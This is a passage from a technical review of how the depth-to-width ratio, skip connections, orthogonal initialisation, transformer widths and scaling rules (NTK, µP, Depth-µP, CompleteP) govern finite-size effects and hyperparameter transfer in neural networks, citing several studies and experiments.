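
$$C_W = 2(1-\gamma^2)\ \text{for ReLU}, \qquad C_W = 1-\gamma^2\ \text{for linear and tanh},$$

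with no bias variance. The customary choice, $\gamma = 1$, would require all the starting weights to be zero. With any positive weight variance, a ReLU network with $\gamma = 1$ has a signal that grows exponentially with depth unless some other mechanism controls it.

At criticality, the coefficient $\nu$ becomes

$$\nu(\gamma) = (1-\gamma^2)\left[(1-\gamma^2)\,\nu_0 + 4\gamma^2\right]$$

for ReLU and linear networks, where $\nu_0$ is the value without skip connections, and

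$$\nu(\gamma) = \tfrac{2}{3}(1-\gamma^4)$$

for tanh. In the first formula, the $\nu_0$ term is the randomness that each layer's weights add, which is smaller because the weights are smaller. The $4\gamma^2$ term arises because the new signal overlaps by chance with the one that the skip connection carries forward, and this overlap randomly lengthens or shortens the total.

In both cases $\nu$ falls steadily to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Putting $\nu(\gamma)$ into the formula for $r^*$ gives these values for ten outputs and a width of 1,000:

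| $\gamma^2$ | $\nu$, ReLU | Best depth, ReLU | $\nu$, tanh | Best depth, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16 layers | 0.67 | 120 layers |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | 0.50 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 195 | 0.13 | 632 |

The formula can also give the best skip weight for a chosen depth. A 40-layer ReLU network of width 1,000 with ten outputs needs $\nu = 2$, which corresponds to $\gamma \approx 0.74$ and $C_W \approx 0.90$. If the network has fewer than 16 layers, no value of $\gamma$ satisfies the formula, because $\nu$ would have to be greater than 5. The two-term mutual information is then highest with no skip connections at all. Roberts and Yaida conclude that, by this criterion, skip connections help only when $r$ exceeds the best ratio for a plain network:

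$$r > \frac{4}{(20+3n_L)\,\nu_0}.$$

This threshold has the same flaw as $r^*$. The full mutual information rises with $\nu r$, and skip connections lower $\nu$, so they should reduce the mutual information at any depth. The fall in $\nu$ does not depend on the choice of objective. It means that skip connections slow the build-up of random variation, which is a good reason to expect them to make deep networks easier to train.

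### Tests on trained networks

The formula for $r^*$ describes networks before training, so only experiments can show whether it also predicts which trained networks are most accurate. Sundberg and Furnstahl (2025), in *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks*, tested this with networks that predict the binding energy of an atomic nucleus from its numbers of protons and neutrons. The binding energy is the energy needed to separate the nucleus into those particles.

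They used ReLU networks with one output and four layers (three hidden layers and the output layer), and varied the width from 1 to 2,000. They trained up to 100 networks at each width by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random part of the data. For one output the formula gives $r^* = 0.035$, or a width of 115. The table shows some of their results, where the error is the root-mean-square difference from the measured energies in millions of electronvolts (MeV):

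| Width | $r$ | Mean error (MeV) | Standard deviation between runs (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 35.3 | 31.6 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 6.05 | 12.0 |
| 60 | 0.067 | 2.90 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 0.044 | 2.62 | 0.30 |
| 115 | 0.035 | 2.54 | 0.23 |
| 120 | 0.033 | 2.53 | 0.22 |
| 180 | 0.022 | 2.60 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.008 | 3.15 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 4.04 | 0.19 |

The mean error was lowest at a width of 120, very close to the prediction, but it was within 4% of that minimum at every width tested from 90 to 180.

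This agreement is hard to interpret, because a network with one output does not have two groups of output neurons. The formula still gives a number, but it corresponds to the mutual information between two halves of a single neuron. The experiment also varied only the width, so the result could reflect a best width or a best number of weights rather than a best ratio. Testing a second set of networks, with eight layers, would help separate these explanations, since the formula predicts a best width of 230 at that depth.

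Sundberg and Furnstahl also interpret $r^*$ as the ratio above which networks begin to fail. Networks that failed to train had errors of around 72 MeV. The standard deviations at widths of 50 or more are too small for any such failures to have occurred there, so failures began only when $r$ was close to 0.1, about three times $r^*$. At that ratio, the NTK of a ReLU network varies between seeds by about two thirds of its mean. The failures are therefore consistent with the theory of seed noise, but they do not show that networks begin to fail at $r^*$.

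Another experiment in the same work suggests a greater best depth. Sundberg and Furnstahl trained networks of width 100 with one, two, four and eight hidden layers. With critical starting weights, the training loss kept falling as depth increased to eight hidden layers, where $r$ is 0.09. The formula puts the best depth for a ReLU network of this width at 3.5 layers. Training loss only measures how well the networks fitted their training data, and the depth that gives the best predictions on new data could be different.

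The choice of training algorithm affected accuracy more than small changes in $r$ near the minimum did. The best critical network trained by stochastic gradient descent had an error of about 1.9 MeV. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the error was about 1.2 MeV whether or not the starting weights were critical. Sundberg and Furnstahl do not report how the best width changes under Adam, and they note that the theory does not yet include a rule for setting Adam's learning rates.

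*Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights* (Day, Kahn and Roberts, 2023) describes the idea that a best ratio exists as speculation. Its image classification experiments compared independent Gaussian starting weights with random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of any signal. The two did about equally well when $r$ was small, but the orthogonal weights did better when depth was close to width, and there they also reduced the fluctuations of the NTK during training. This supports the idea that random variation harms networks at large $r$, although the comparison was not designed to find the best ratio.

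## How skip connections and other designs change the rule

The rule that finite-size effects grow with the depth-to-width ratio $r = L/n$ comes from plain fully connected networks, where each layer adds independent random variation of order $1/n$. Other designs make each layer's variation smaller or make the layers depend on one another, so $r$ no longer controls finite-size effects.

### Residual networks with small branches

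A residual network adds each layer's output to the existing signal instead of replacing the signal. The added part is the branch. Hayou (2024), in *Commutative Scaling of Width and Depth in Deep Neural Networks*, studies ReLU networks of the form

$$Y_\ell = Y_{\ell-1} + \alpha\, W_\ell\,\sigma(Y_{\ell-1}),$$

where the weights have variance $1/n$ and $\alpha$ is a multiplier on the branch. The mean square of the signal grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha^2/2$ per layer. With $\alpha = 1$, fifty layers multiply it by more than 600 million. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$, the total growth never exceeds $\sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$, however deep the network is. A smaller multiplier such as $1/L$ also keeps the signal stable, but the hidden layers then have no effect on the kernel in the limit of large depth.

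The same multiplier limits the random variation. In a linear network, the squared length of the signal varies mainly because the branch output points partly along or against the existing signal. This overlap changes the squared length by a random fraction with variance $4\alpha^2/n$. If $\alpha^2 = 1/L$, each layer contributes $4/(Ln)$ and all $L$ layers together contribute $4/n$. For 100 layers of 100 neurons, the total is 0.04, whereas in a plain linear network of the same shape the logarithm of the squared signal size has a variance of 2. ReLU changes the constant but not the dependence on $n$. When the multipliers are small but differ between layers, the sum of their squares, divided by $n$, replaces $L/n$.

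If skip connections have a fixed weight $\gamma$ below 1, every layer still adds variation of order $1/n$, so the total still grows with $L/n$, but with a smaller coefficient $\nu$. The total stops depending on this ratio when the branches shrink as the network gets deeper. Setting $1-\gamma^2 = 1/L$ in the formula for the critical skip weight makes $\nu$ about $4/L$ for a linear network, so $\nu r$ is again $4/n$.

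### When the order of the limits does not matter

In a plain network, the result of making both width and depth infinite depends on which grows faster. Two limits commute if the result is the same whatever the order or relative speed. Hayou proves that they commute at initialisation for residual networks with $1/\sqrt{L}$ branches. The theorem concerns the covariance of the signals for two inputs, averaged over the neurons of a layer. Its root-mean-square distance from a fixed limit is at most a constant times

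$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{L}.$$

Both terms vanish as the network grows, whether it is wide, deep or square. An earlier proof by Hayou and Greg Yang had a depth error of $1/\sqrt{L}$. They took the depth to infinity first, which leaves a random process at every finite width. Taking the width to infinity first removes the randomness and leaves a smooth curve, which $L$ steps approximate with an error of only $1/L$.

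In this limit, the correlation $\rho$ between the signals for two inputs follows an equation with no random term:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\arcsin\rho}{\pi} - \frac{\rho}{2}\right].$$

The equation runs from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ at every depth, while the equation for shaped fully connected networks runs to $t = r$. Two inputs that start at right angles therefore end up about 82 degrees apart in any large network of this kind, compared with about 5 degrees in a plain ReLU network of 100 layers.

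Hayou's simulations show that the ratio matters little here. At width 256, increasing the depth from 2 layers to 256 raised $r$ from 0.008 to 1, but the error in the covariance rose only from 0.013 to 0.018. At width 16,384 and depth 256, the error was 0.00016.

Hayou also simulated networks with equal width and depth, up to 4,000. The covariance converged to the predicted value in the residual network, but it stayed random in a shaped fully connected network and in a shaped residual network with a skip weight of 1/2. A fixed skip weight below 1 shrinks the direct contribution of each early layer exponentially with depth, so the network behaves much like one without skip connections.

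### Commuting limits during training

These results require the weights of different layers to be independent, which is true only before training. A gradient step changes each layer's weights by an amount that depends on the signal from all earlier layers and the gradient from all later ones. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) extends the theorem to training despite this dependence.

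Their network is linear, with $1/\sqrt{L}$ branches. Its last layer has a factor of $1/n$, as in the mean-field parametrisation. They train it with clipped gradient descent, which caps the total size of each update. For any fixed number of steps $T$, the root-mean-square difference between the network's output and a deterministic limit is at most

$$C_T\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\right),$$

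where $C_T$ does not depend on width or depth.

Without clipping, a weaker result holds. After one step, the output of a large network is very likely to be close to $\eta\, y\, q_0\, e$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y$ is the target and $q_0$ is the mean square of the input. This value does not depend on $r$. However, at any fixed width the mean square of the output goes to infinity as depth increases, because rare draws of the starting weights produce enormous first updates. The average over networks is therefore very different from the typical case, as it is for plain networks at large $r$.

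Zhang and Hayou tested the theory on a synthetic regression problem with 128 examples and on HIGGS, a physics data set with 28 features and two classes. They trained for 15 steps on the regression problem and for two passes through the data on HIGGS. They enlarged the networks along five paths, with $r$ equal to 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and used five random seeds for each configuration. The outputs differed between paths in small networks but approached a common value as width and depth grew. In the regression task, the smaller of width and depth reached 3,072.

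They then fixed either the width or the depth at 12,288 and varied the other. The error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with width. With depth, it fell roughly as $1/L$ after the first few steps, faster than the theorem guarantees. Width and depth contribute separate errors, so the ratio alone cannot predict their total. Doubling both keeps the ratio fixed but cuts the width error by about 29% and the depth error by half.

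The limit has no exact formula in these experiments, so Zhang and Hayou estimated it by averaging the outputs of their largest networks. Tests with five nonlinear activation functions, including ReLU and tanh, showed the same convergence, but these networks trained for only ten steps and their smaller dimension was at most 256. $C_T$ can also grow with the number of steps, so the theorem does not guarantee that the ratio remains unimportant over a long training run. Zhang and Hayou cite a separate proof that the limits commute during training when the branches are scaled by $1/L$, but that scaling leads to quite different dynamics.

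### Orthogonal starting weights

Because orthogonal matrices preserve length, the signal in a linear network with orthogonal weights keeps exactly the same size through every layer. Day and colleagues worked out how much of this benefit remains in nonlinear networks.

For weights scaled so that $W^TW = C_W I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, the recursion for the four-point vertex becomes

$$V^{(\ell+1)} = C_W^2\left(\langle\sigma^4\rangle - 3\langle\sigma^2\rangle^2\right) + \chi^2\,V^{(\ell)}.$$

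The only change from independent Gaussian weights is the factor of 3. At criticality, the results to leading order in $1/n$ are:

| Activation | $V/K^2$ at layer $\ell$, Gaussian weights | $V/K^2$ at layer $\ell$, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | about $2\ell$ | $-2$ |
| Tanh | about $2\ell/3$ | $-2$ |
| ReLU | about $5\ell$ | $3\ell - 5$ |

In linear networks, $V/K^2$ is $-2$ because the sum of the squared preactivations is fixed. When one neuron has an unusually large preactivation, the others must on average have smaller ones. In a deep tanh network, the signals are so small that tanh is nearly linear, and $V/K^2$ also approaches $-2$.

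Orthogonal weights help much less with ReLU. They preserve the length of the signal, but ReLU then removes the negative part, and the fraction of the squared length that remains varies from one draw of the weights to the next. This adds 3 to $V/K^2$ at each layer, so a ReLU network with orthogonal weights still follows the $L/n$ rule. With Gaussian weights, random changes in length from the matrix add another 2, which gives the usual coefficient of 5.

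Day and colleagues checked these predictions on 1,000 random networks of width 100 with ten hidden layers. The agreement was excellent at small depths, but the results deviated from the predictions at larger depths, especially for ReLU. They attribute these deviations to corrections of order $(\ell/n)^2$.

Day and colleagues did not derive the corresponding result for the NTK, but they measured its first-order statistics in random tanh networks, including how much the NTK varies and how it would change during training. In networks of width 20 with 30 hidden layers and Gaussian weights, these statistics grew exponentially once the depth approached the width. With orthogonal weights, they levelled off at a depth of about 20, close to the values that networks of width 50 were approaching. Day and colleagues conclude that depth itself has a weak effect on orthogonal networks up to about 20 layers,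 and that the depth-to-width ratio has no special role.

The training results support this. Day and colleagues trained tanh networks of width 30 and 100 on MNIST, with between 1 and 50 hidden layers, and networks of width 30 on CIFAR-10. With Gaussian weights, training slowed and test loss kept rising as depth increased. With orthogonal weights, the test loss on MNIST was roughly constant beyond about 20 layers at both widths, although $r$ at that depth is about 0.7 for width 30 and 0.2 for width 100. The CIFAR-10 results were noisier but similar.

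Orthogonal weights improved the test loss by only a few percent, and the best networks were shallow with or without them. At width 30, the best depth was three hidden layers on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. This fits the information-theoretic estimate of 3.6 layers for tanh, but at width 100 the estimate rises to 12 layers, and the best networks were shallower than that. The best depth did not grow in proportion to width, which it would have done if the best depth-to-width ratio were fixed.

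### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weight matrix $W$ at every step, so the number of steps, $t$, acts as its depth. Reusing the matrix makes finite-width effects appear after about $\sqrt{n}$ steps, compared with roughly $n$ layers in a feedforward network.

When the same random matrix acts at every step, it stretches the same directions each time, whereas with an independent matrix in each layer, a direction that one layer stretches has no special importance in the next. Reusing the matrix therefore makes the effect correlated across pairs of steps, and $t$ steps contain about $t^2/2$ pairs. If each pair contributes an amount of order $1/n$, the total becomes important when $t^2/n$ is of order one.

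*How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* gives an exact formula for linear recurrences, which confirms this estimate. Suppose that the state after $t$ steps is $W^t x$ and that the entries of $W$ are independent complex Gaussians with variance $1/n$. Relative to its starting value, the average squared size of the signal is

$$Q_{n,t} = \frac{n}{(t+1)(t+2)}\left[\prod_{j=0}^{t+1}\left(1+\frac{j}{n}\right) - \prod_{j=0}^{t+1}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)\right].$$

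The factor $1 + j/n$ increases with $j$, so each step amplifies the signal more than the one before. When $t$ and $n$ are large and $t = c\sqrt{n}$, the formula simplifies to

$$Q_{n,t} \to \frac{2}{c^2}\sinh\left(\frac{c^2}{2}\right).$$

At width 10,000, where $\sqrt{n} = 100$, the average squared signal size is 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, about 10 after 300 and about 180 after 400. In a feedforward linear network of the same width, the average stays at exactly 1, and the variance between draws is only about 0.08 after 400 layers.

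The growth affects gradients too, because they pass backwards through the same matrix. The usual initial weight variance of $1/n$, which keeps signals stable at infinite width, therefore becomes unsuitable for long sequences. This problem doesn't appear in infinite-width theory, which gives the same signal sizes for recurrent and feedforward networks.

The theorem assumes complex weights, which many modern linear recurrent models use. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* also proves that signals grow at least as fast with real Gaussian weights. The theorem does not cover nonlinear recurrences, but in simulations, signals grew even faster in recurrences with ReLU and leaky ReLU than in linear ones. Feedforward networks with the same activations remained stable.

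### Width and depth in a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of $n$ numbers. It alternates between attention blocks, which update each token's numbers using information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A skip connection adds each block's output to its input.

Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, analyse this architecture with the methods of Roberts and Yaida. It has several widths:

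- the model dimension $n$, which is the length of each token's representation;
- the feed-forward width $Mn$, where $M$ is usually 4;
- the number of attention heads $H$, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel;
- the number of channels per head, $C = n/H$.

Depth is ambiguous as well. Dinan and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, while descriptions of commercial models usually count a pair as one layer. Take a transformer with 24 such layers, a model dimension of 1,024 and 16 heads:

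| Depth | Width | Depth divided by width |
|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | feed-forward width, 4,096 | 0.006 |
| 24 layers | model dimension, 1,024 | 0.023 |
| 48 blocks | model dimension, 1,024 | 0.047 |
| 24 layers | channels per head, 64 | 0.38 |
| 24 layers | number of heads, 16 | 1.5 |

These values range from one that would be safely small in a plain ReLU network to one far too large for first-order theory. A transformer's depth-to-width ratio is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which depth and which width are used.

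A transformer's widths also have different effects. A feed-forward block is a small fully connected network, and *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) notes that it becomes a Gaussian process as its own width grows, even if the model dimension is fixed. Each attention head compares tokens using scores, which are sums over the head's $C$ channels. Dinan and colleagues show that these scores are Gaussian up to corrections of order $1/C$. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), the scores remain correlated with one another even in the limit.

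Even when $n$ and $C$ are large, the output of attention with the usual scaling becomes Gaussian only as the number of heads $H$ also goes to infinity. Each head turns its scores into attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from the others. These weights stay random however many channels there are. For given weights the output is Gaussian, but its variance depends on an average over the heads. If there are few heads, this average differs from one draw to the next, just as the variance $S$ does in a fully connected layer with few neurons. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) makes the same point about the number of heads.

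Since the number of heads $H$ times the dimension per head $C$ equals the width $n$, $1/H$ and $1/C$ cannot both be smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$. An attention block can therefore be much further from its Gaussian limit than a fully connected layer of width $n$. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) also treats the limits of large $H$ and large $C$ separately during training. With infinitely many heads, the heads continue to follow a distribution as they learn, instead of all becoming the same.

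The number of tokens is another dimension, so $L/n$ is not the only ratio involved. *Mind the Gap* (2024) fixes the ratio of tokens to model dimension to study rank collapse, in which the representations of different tokens become nearly identical. Its analysis also considers width and depth together.

### What normalisation changes

Standard transformers also have layer normalisation, which rescales each token's signal to a fixed size before it enters a block. Every block therefore adds a similar amount, and Dinan and colleagues find that the kernel grows in proportion to depth rather than exponentially.

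Dinan and colleagues deliberately leave out the finite-width analysis, which they estimate would have made their work four times as long. Their theory therefore provides no equivalent of the $L/n$ rule. A simple case suggests that the answer could be very different, however. Consider one token that passes only through ReLU feed-forward blocks, and ignore its initial embedding. Because of normalisation, the size of each block's output does not depend on how large the signal was before. The random variances of the blocks are then independent and add together, whereas in a plain network they multiply. Relative to the square of its mean, the variance of the total is

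$$\frac{5}{MnL}.$$

This departure from a Gaussian shrinks as the network gets deeper. The calculation leaves out attention and the relationship between tokens, so it cannot establish a rule for whole transformers, but it shows that the $L/n$ rule does not automatically apply to them.

The size of the branches also matters. According to Hayou, the language model GPT-2 used the $1/\sqrt{L}$ factor in its starting weights. *The Shaped Transformer* (2023) instead modifies attention so that each token initially attends mostly to itself, and reduces the influence of the attention scores as width increases. When width and depth grow together, the covariance of its signals follows a stochastic differential equation whose outcome depends on $r$. Skip connections control the strength of both the equation's steady drift and its random shocks. The depth-to-width ratio therefore matters in some transformers,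 depending on how their designers scale the attention and the skip connections.

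## How the scaling of weights and learning rates changes what to hold fixed

In a plain fully connected network, feature learning grows with $L/n$ under NTK scaling, the rule for initial weights and learning rates that Roberts and Yaida use in their results on training. Under other rules, feature learning depends on a different combination of depth and width, so fixing $L/n$ does not keep it constant. Some rules for residual networks allow depth and width to grow at almost any relative rate.

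### NTK scaling and µP in a small network

The best-known alternative to NTK scaling is the maximal-update parametrisation (µP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021. It extends the mean-field parametrisation to deep networks. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, get from NTK scaling to µP by multiplying the output by a constant $c$. With one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, the output is

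$$f = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\sigma(h_j),$$

where $h_j$ is the preactivation of neuron $j$ and the weights $v_j$ start with variance 1. Let $g$ be the derivative of the error with respect to the output. If the input has a suitable length, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves each preactivation by

$$\Delta h_j = -\eta\,g\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\,v_j\,\sigma'(h_j).$$

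These $n$ small changes all push the output in the same direction. Together they change it by $-\eta g c^2$ times an average over the neurons, so the learning rate must be proportional to $1/c^2$ for the output to move equally fast at every width. Each preactivation then moves by about $1/(c\sqrt{n})$.

NTK scaling sets $c = 1$ and µP sets $c = 1/\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out constants that do not depend on width, the two compare as follows:

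| | NTK scaling | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the last sum | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to $n$ |
| Output before training | 1 | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Change in a hidden preactivation in one step | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1 |
| The same change at width 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same change at width 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

Atanasov and colleagues also compared the two rules on image classification. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10 for a few epochs. They matched the rules so that a network with 64 channels (the equivalent of width) trained identically under both. As they added channels, the test loss rose under NTK scaling and fell under µP. They kept the depth fixed, so the experiment does not test NTK scaling with depth growing in proportion to width.

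### Yaida's family of scaling rules

NTK scaling and µP are the two ends of a continuous range. Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, derived the range from two requirements. Signals in the hidden layers must keep a size of order one, and every layer must contribute about equally to the NTK. The output layer is exempt from the first requirement, because an output that starts very small can still reach a normal size during training. This exemption leaves one free number, $s$, between 0 and 1. Relative to NTK scaling, the rule for a given $s$ makes two changes:

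- It divides the initial variance of the last layer's weights and biases by $n^s$.
- It multiplies the learning rate of every other layer by $n^s$.

In the small network above, this corresponds to $c = n^{-s/2}$. NTK scaling is $s = 0$ and µP is $s = 1$. A negative $s$ would make the outputs too large, and an $s$ above 1 would make the NTK change too much. After Yaida posted the paper, Greg Yang pointed out that his 2021 work with Hu includes the same family, called "uniform parametrization".

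Yaida then calculated how much the NTK changes during training, and found that the leading effect is proportional to

$$\frac{L}{n^{1-s}}.$$

The dNTK, which gives the first-order change in the NTK, contributes at order $L/n$ for every $s$. It averages to zero unless it is multiplied by the output, and the initial output shrinks as $s$ increases, which cancels the effect of the higher learning rate. The next-order change has a nonzero average without this factor, so its contribution grows with $s$, as $L/n^{1-s}$. The small network has the same dependence on width, since each preactivation moves by $n^{-(1-s)/2}$, whose square is $1/n^{1-s}$.

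To keep feature learning constant as a network grows, depth must therefore grow in proportion to $n^{1-s}$. Doubling the width means doubling the depth at $s = 0$, multiplying it by about 1.41 at $s = 1/2$, and leaving it alone at $s = 1$. Starting from 8 layers of 256 neurons, three doublings give these depths:

| Width | Depth at $s=0$ | Depth at $s=1/2$ | Depth at $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
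| 512 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 23 | 8 |
| $L/n$ at width 2,048 | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

Each doubling multiplies the number of weights by about 8, 5.7 and 4 respectively.

The last row matters because the NTK's random variation between seeds still has an effect of order $L/n$ across the whole family. At $s = 0$ feature learning depends on the same ratio, but at any larger $s$ it scales differently. A network scaled up according to the $s = 1/2$ column keeps learning features at the same rate, while its seed noise falls.

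The perturbative expansion works when $L/n^{1-s}$ is small, so larger values of $s$ are harder to analyse. At $s = 1$ this quantity is the depth $L$, which is never small, so all the higher corrections matter, a case physicists call strongly coupled.

Yaida's calculation applies to fully connected networks that have smooth activation functions (which excludes ReLU) and are trained by gradient descent. It shows how feature learning scales, but not which value of $s$ gives the most accurate networks. Yaida left that question open and doubted that one rule would be best for every problem.

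### The LessWrong exchange

If µP networks learn features at any width, the importance of $L/n$ might be a side effect of NTK scaling. Users of the forum LessWrong discussed this possibility in 2022, under a post by jylin04 that summarised and praised Roberts and Yaida's book.

A critic argued that the book's results apply to networks with a poor parametrisation. With µP, wide networks learn features at fixed depth, and settings tuned on a small network also work on a large one. The ratio would then only measure how much NTK scaling harms a network as it gets wider. The critic added that the expansion is most accurate near the infinite-width limit, where networks can hardly learn features, and that if adding parameters makes a network worse, the parametrisation is probably at fault.

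Roberts replied first, and then Roberts and Yaida replied together. They made four main points:

- Finite networks learn features under both rules, and infinitely large networks can do so under NTK scaling if depth grows with width.
- NTK scaling is close to common practice and much easier to analyse than µP.
- Many practical networks, from simple fully connected ones to GPT-3, perform well at ratios of about 0.01 to 0.1. The first correction should be fairly accurate there, because the error is of order $r^2$.
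- At a fixed width, a deeper network has more seed noise under either rule, so µP does not make the ratio irrelevant.

They regarded the choice between the two rules as an empirical question.

The critic accepted that finite networks learn features under both rules, but disagreed about what happens as networks grow. Atanasov and colleagues' experiment supports the critic in the common case where width increases at fixed depth. Yaida's analysis supports the reply that NTK scaling can also preserve feature learning, but only if depth grows as fast as width, and enlarging a network that way takes a lot of compute.

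The argument from practical ratios has held up less well. In a plain ReLU network, the first correction is accurate at $r = 0.01$ but falls well short at $r = 0.1$. GPT-3 is a transformer, so its ratio does not mean the same thing as a fully connected network's.

The claim about seed noise holds for plain fully connected networks, but not for the residual networks with small branches that Zhang and Hayou studied.

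Later evidence also supports the critic's view that the choice of parametrisation matters greatly, although µP may not be the only good one. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) cites a large 2024 study that questioned the assumptions behind µP about how weights and signals align and found a different rule that performed at least as well.

### Depth-µP: dividing each branch by the square root of depth

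µP on its own does not make the best learning rate independent of depth. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result that the largest suitable learning rate under µP falls as $L^{-3/2}$, so making a network four times as deep cuts it by a factor of eight. That result applies to plain ReLU networks and guarantees stability only for the first step, according to Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Tensor Programs VI*.

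Yang and colleagues looked for a rule for residual networks that would allow hyperparameter transfer, meaning that the best learning rate and other settings for a small network remain the best for a large one. Engineers can then tune a cheap network and reuse the settings. They considered networks of the form

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + L^{-a}\,F_\ell(x_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ is the branch and each training step changes its weights by an amount proportional to $L^{-\gamma}$. Two conditions restrict the exponents:

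- Before training, the signal stays bounded only if $a$ is at least 1/2, as in the residual networks that Hayou studied.
- A training step changes each branch's contribution by about $L^{-a-\gamma}$. These changes point in similar directions, so they add up to $L^{1-a-\gamma}$. The total is neither negligible nor explosive only if $a + \gamma = 1$.

The inputs to the activation functions must also stay bounded during training, which requires $a$ to be at most 1. Every $a$ from 1/2 to 1 meets these conditions.

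To choose among them, Yang and colleagues asked how much the signal changes between nearby layers, which they call feature diversity. Over a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the network's depth, the signal changes by about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if $a = 1/2$, but only by about $\epsilon$ if $a$ is larger. For 1% of the layers, that is about 0.1 compared with 0.01. They regard the smaller change as a waste of parameters, because neighbouring layers then do nearly the same thing. Their rule, Depth-µP, therefore uses $a = \gamma = 1/2$. The learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with the Adam optimiser, but stays constant with stochastic gradient descent because the branch factor already shrinks the gradients.

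They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 using residual networks of width 256 with 8 to 1,024 one-layer blocks. With 64 or more blocks, the best learning rate stayed near 0.001, and the training loss kept improving with depth. Without depth scaling, the best learning rate shifted substantially. The deepest network had $r = 4$, a ratio at which a plain ReLU network would be far too random to train.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the rule has limitations when a block contains two or more layers, as transformer blocks do. They found problems with every possible infinite-depth limit for such blocks.

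### CompleteP: dividing each branch by depth

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, chose $a = 1$ for transformers and called the resulting rule CompleteP. It has three criteria:

- Signals and outputs stay stable at initialisation.
- Each block's weights contribute a share of order $1/L$ to the change in the signal.
- No layer becomes "lazy", meaning that its response to a change in any set of weights approaches a linear one as the network grows.

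Only the third criterion separates $a = 1$ from smaller exponents. Consider a block that multiplies its input $h$ by two weights in turn, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and suppose that training changes each weight by $L^{a-1}$. The change in the block's contribution has two parts:

$$\underbrace{L^{-a}\left(w_2\,\Delta w_1 + w_1\,\Delta w_2\right)h}_{\text{order } L^{-1}} \;+\; \underbrace{L^{-a}\,\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2\,h}_{\text{order } L^{a-2}}.$$

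Only the first part is linear in the weight changes. The second is smaller by a factor of $L^{a-1}$. For $a = 1/2$ this factor is 0.1 at 100 layers and 0.01 at 10,000, so a very deep network trains almost as if its blocks were linear in their weights. For $a = 1$ the two parts keep the same relative size at every depth. A one-layer block has no second part, so this argument is not an objection to Depth-µP in the networks Yang and colleagues designed it for.

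The table shows what the two exponents require when a transformer becomes 16 times as deep at the same width:

| | $a = 1/2$ | $a = 1$ (CompleteP) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each branch by | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Multiply the hidden layers' Adam learning rate by | 1/4 | 1 |
| Relative size of the nonlinear part of an update | falls to 1/4 | unchanged |

Dey and colleagues also worked out depth rules for biases, normalisation layers and the small constant that keeps Adam's updates stable. They trained transformer language models of different depths on 300 million tokens. CompleteP was the only rule that kept the best learning rate and initial weight size the same as depth changed, and the only one that consistently lowered the loss of deeper models using the settings tuned for two layers. The rules differed less in their sensitivity to the learning rate when training data grew with the model, but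 CompleteP still gave the lowest loss.

For models with about 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, CompleteP used 11.8% less computation than µP at 32 layers and 34.4% less at 179 layers. The rule with $a = 1/2$ needed more computation than µP at both depths. These comparisons started from hyperparameters tuned on two-layer models, so they are a more direct measure of how well hyperparameters transfer than of how well each rule could perform after retuning. CompleteP also affects which network shapes are efficient.

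*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) largely reconciles the two rules. In its analysis, one-layer blocks allow either exponent, while blocks with two or more layers require $a = 1$. The paper derives this for a linear network and a single training step, then extends it under extra assumptions. In tests on language models like GPT-2, settings transferred reliably under a CompleteP-style rule but often failed to under a Depth-µP-style one.

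*GQA-μP* (2026) reaches the same $1/L$ factor without assuming that layers must not be lazy. It applies µP's usual requirement to the spectral norm of the weights, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a follow-up to CompleteP that covers batch size, training duration and separate settings for each part of a block. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) applies CompleteP's criteria to a different class of optimisers.

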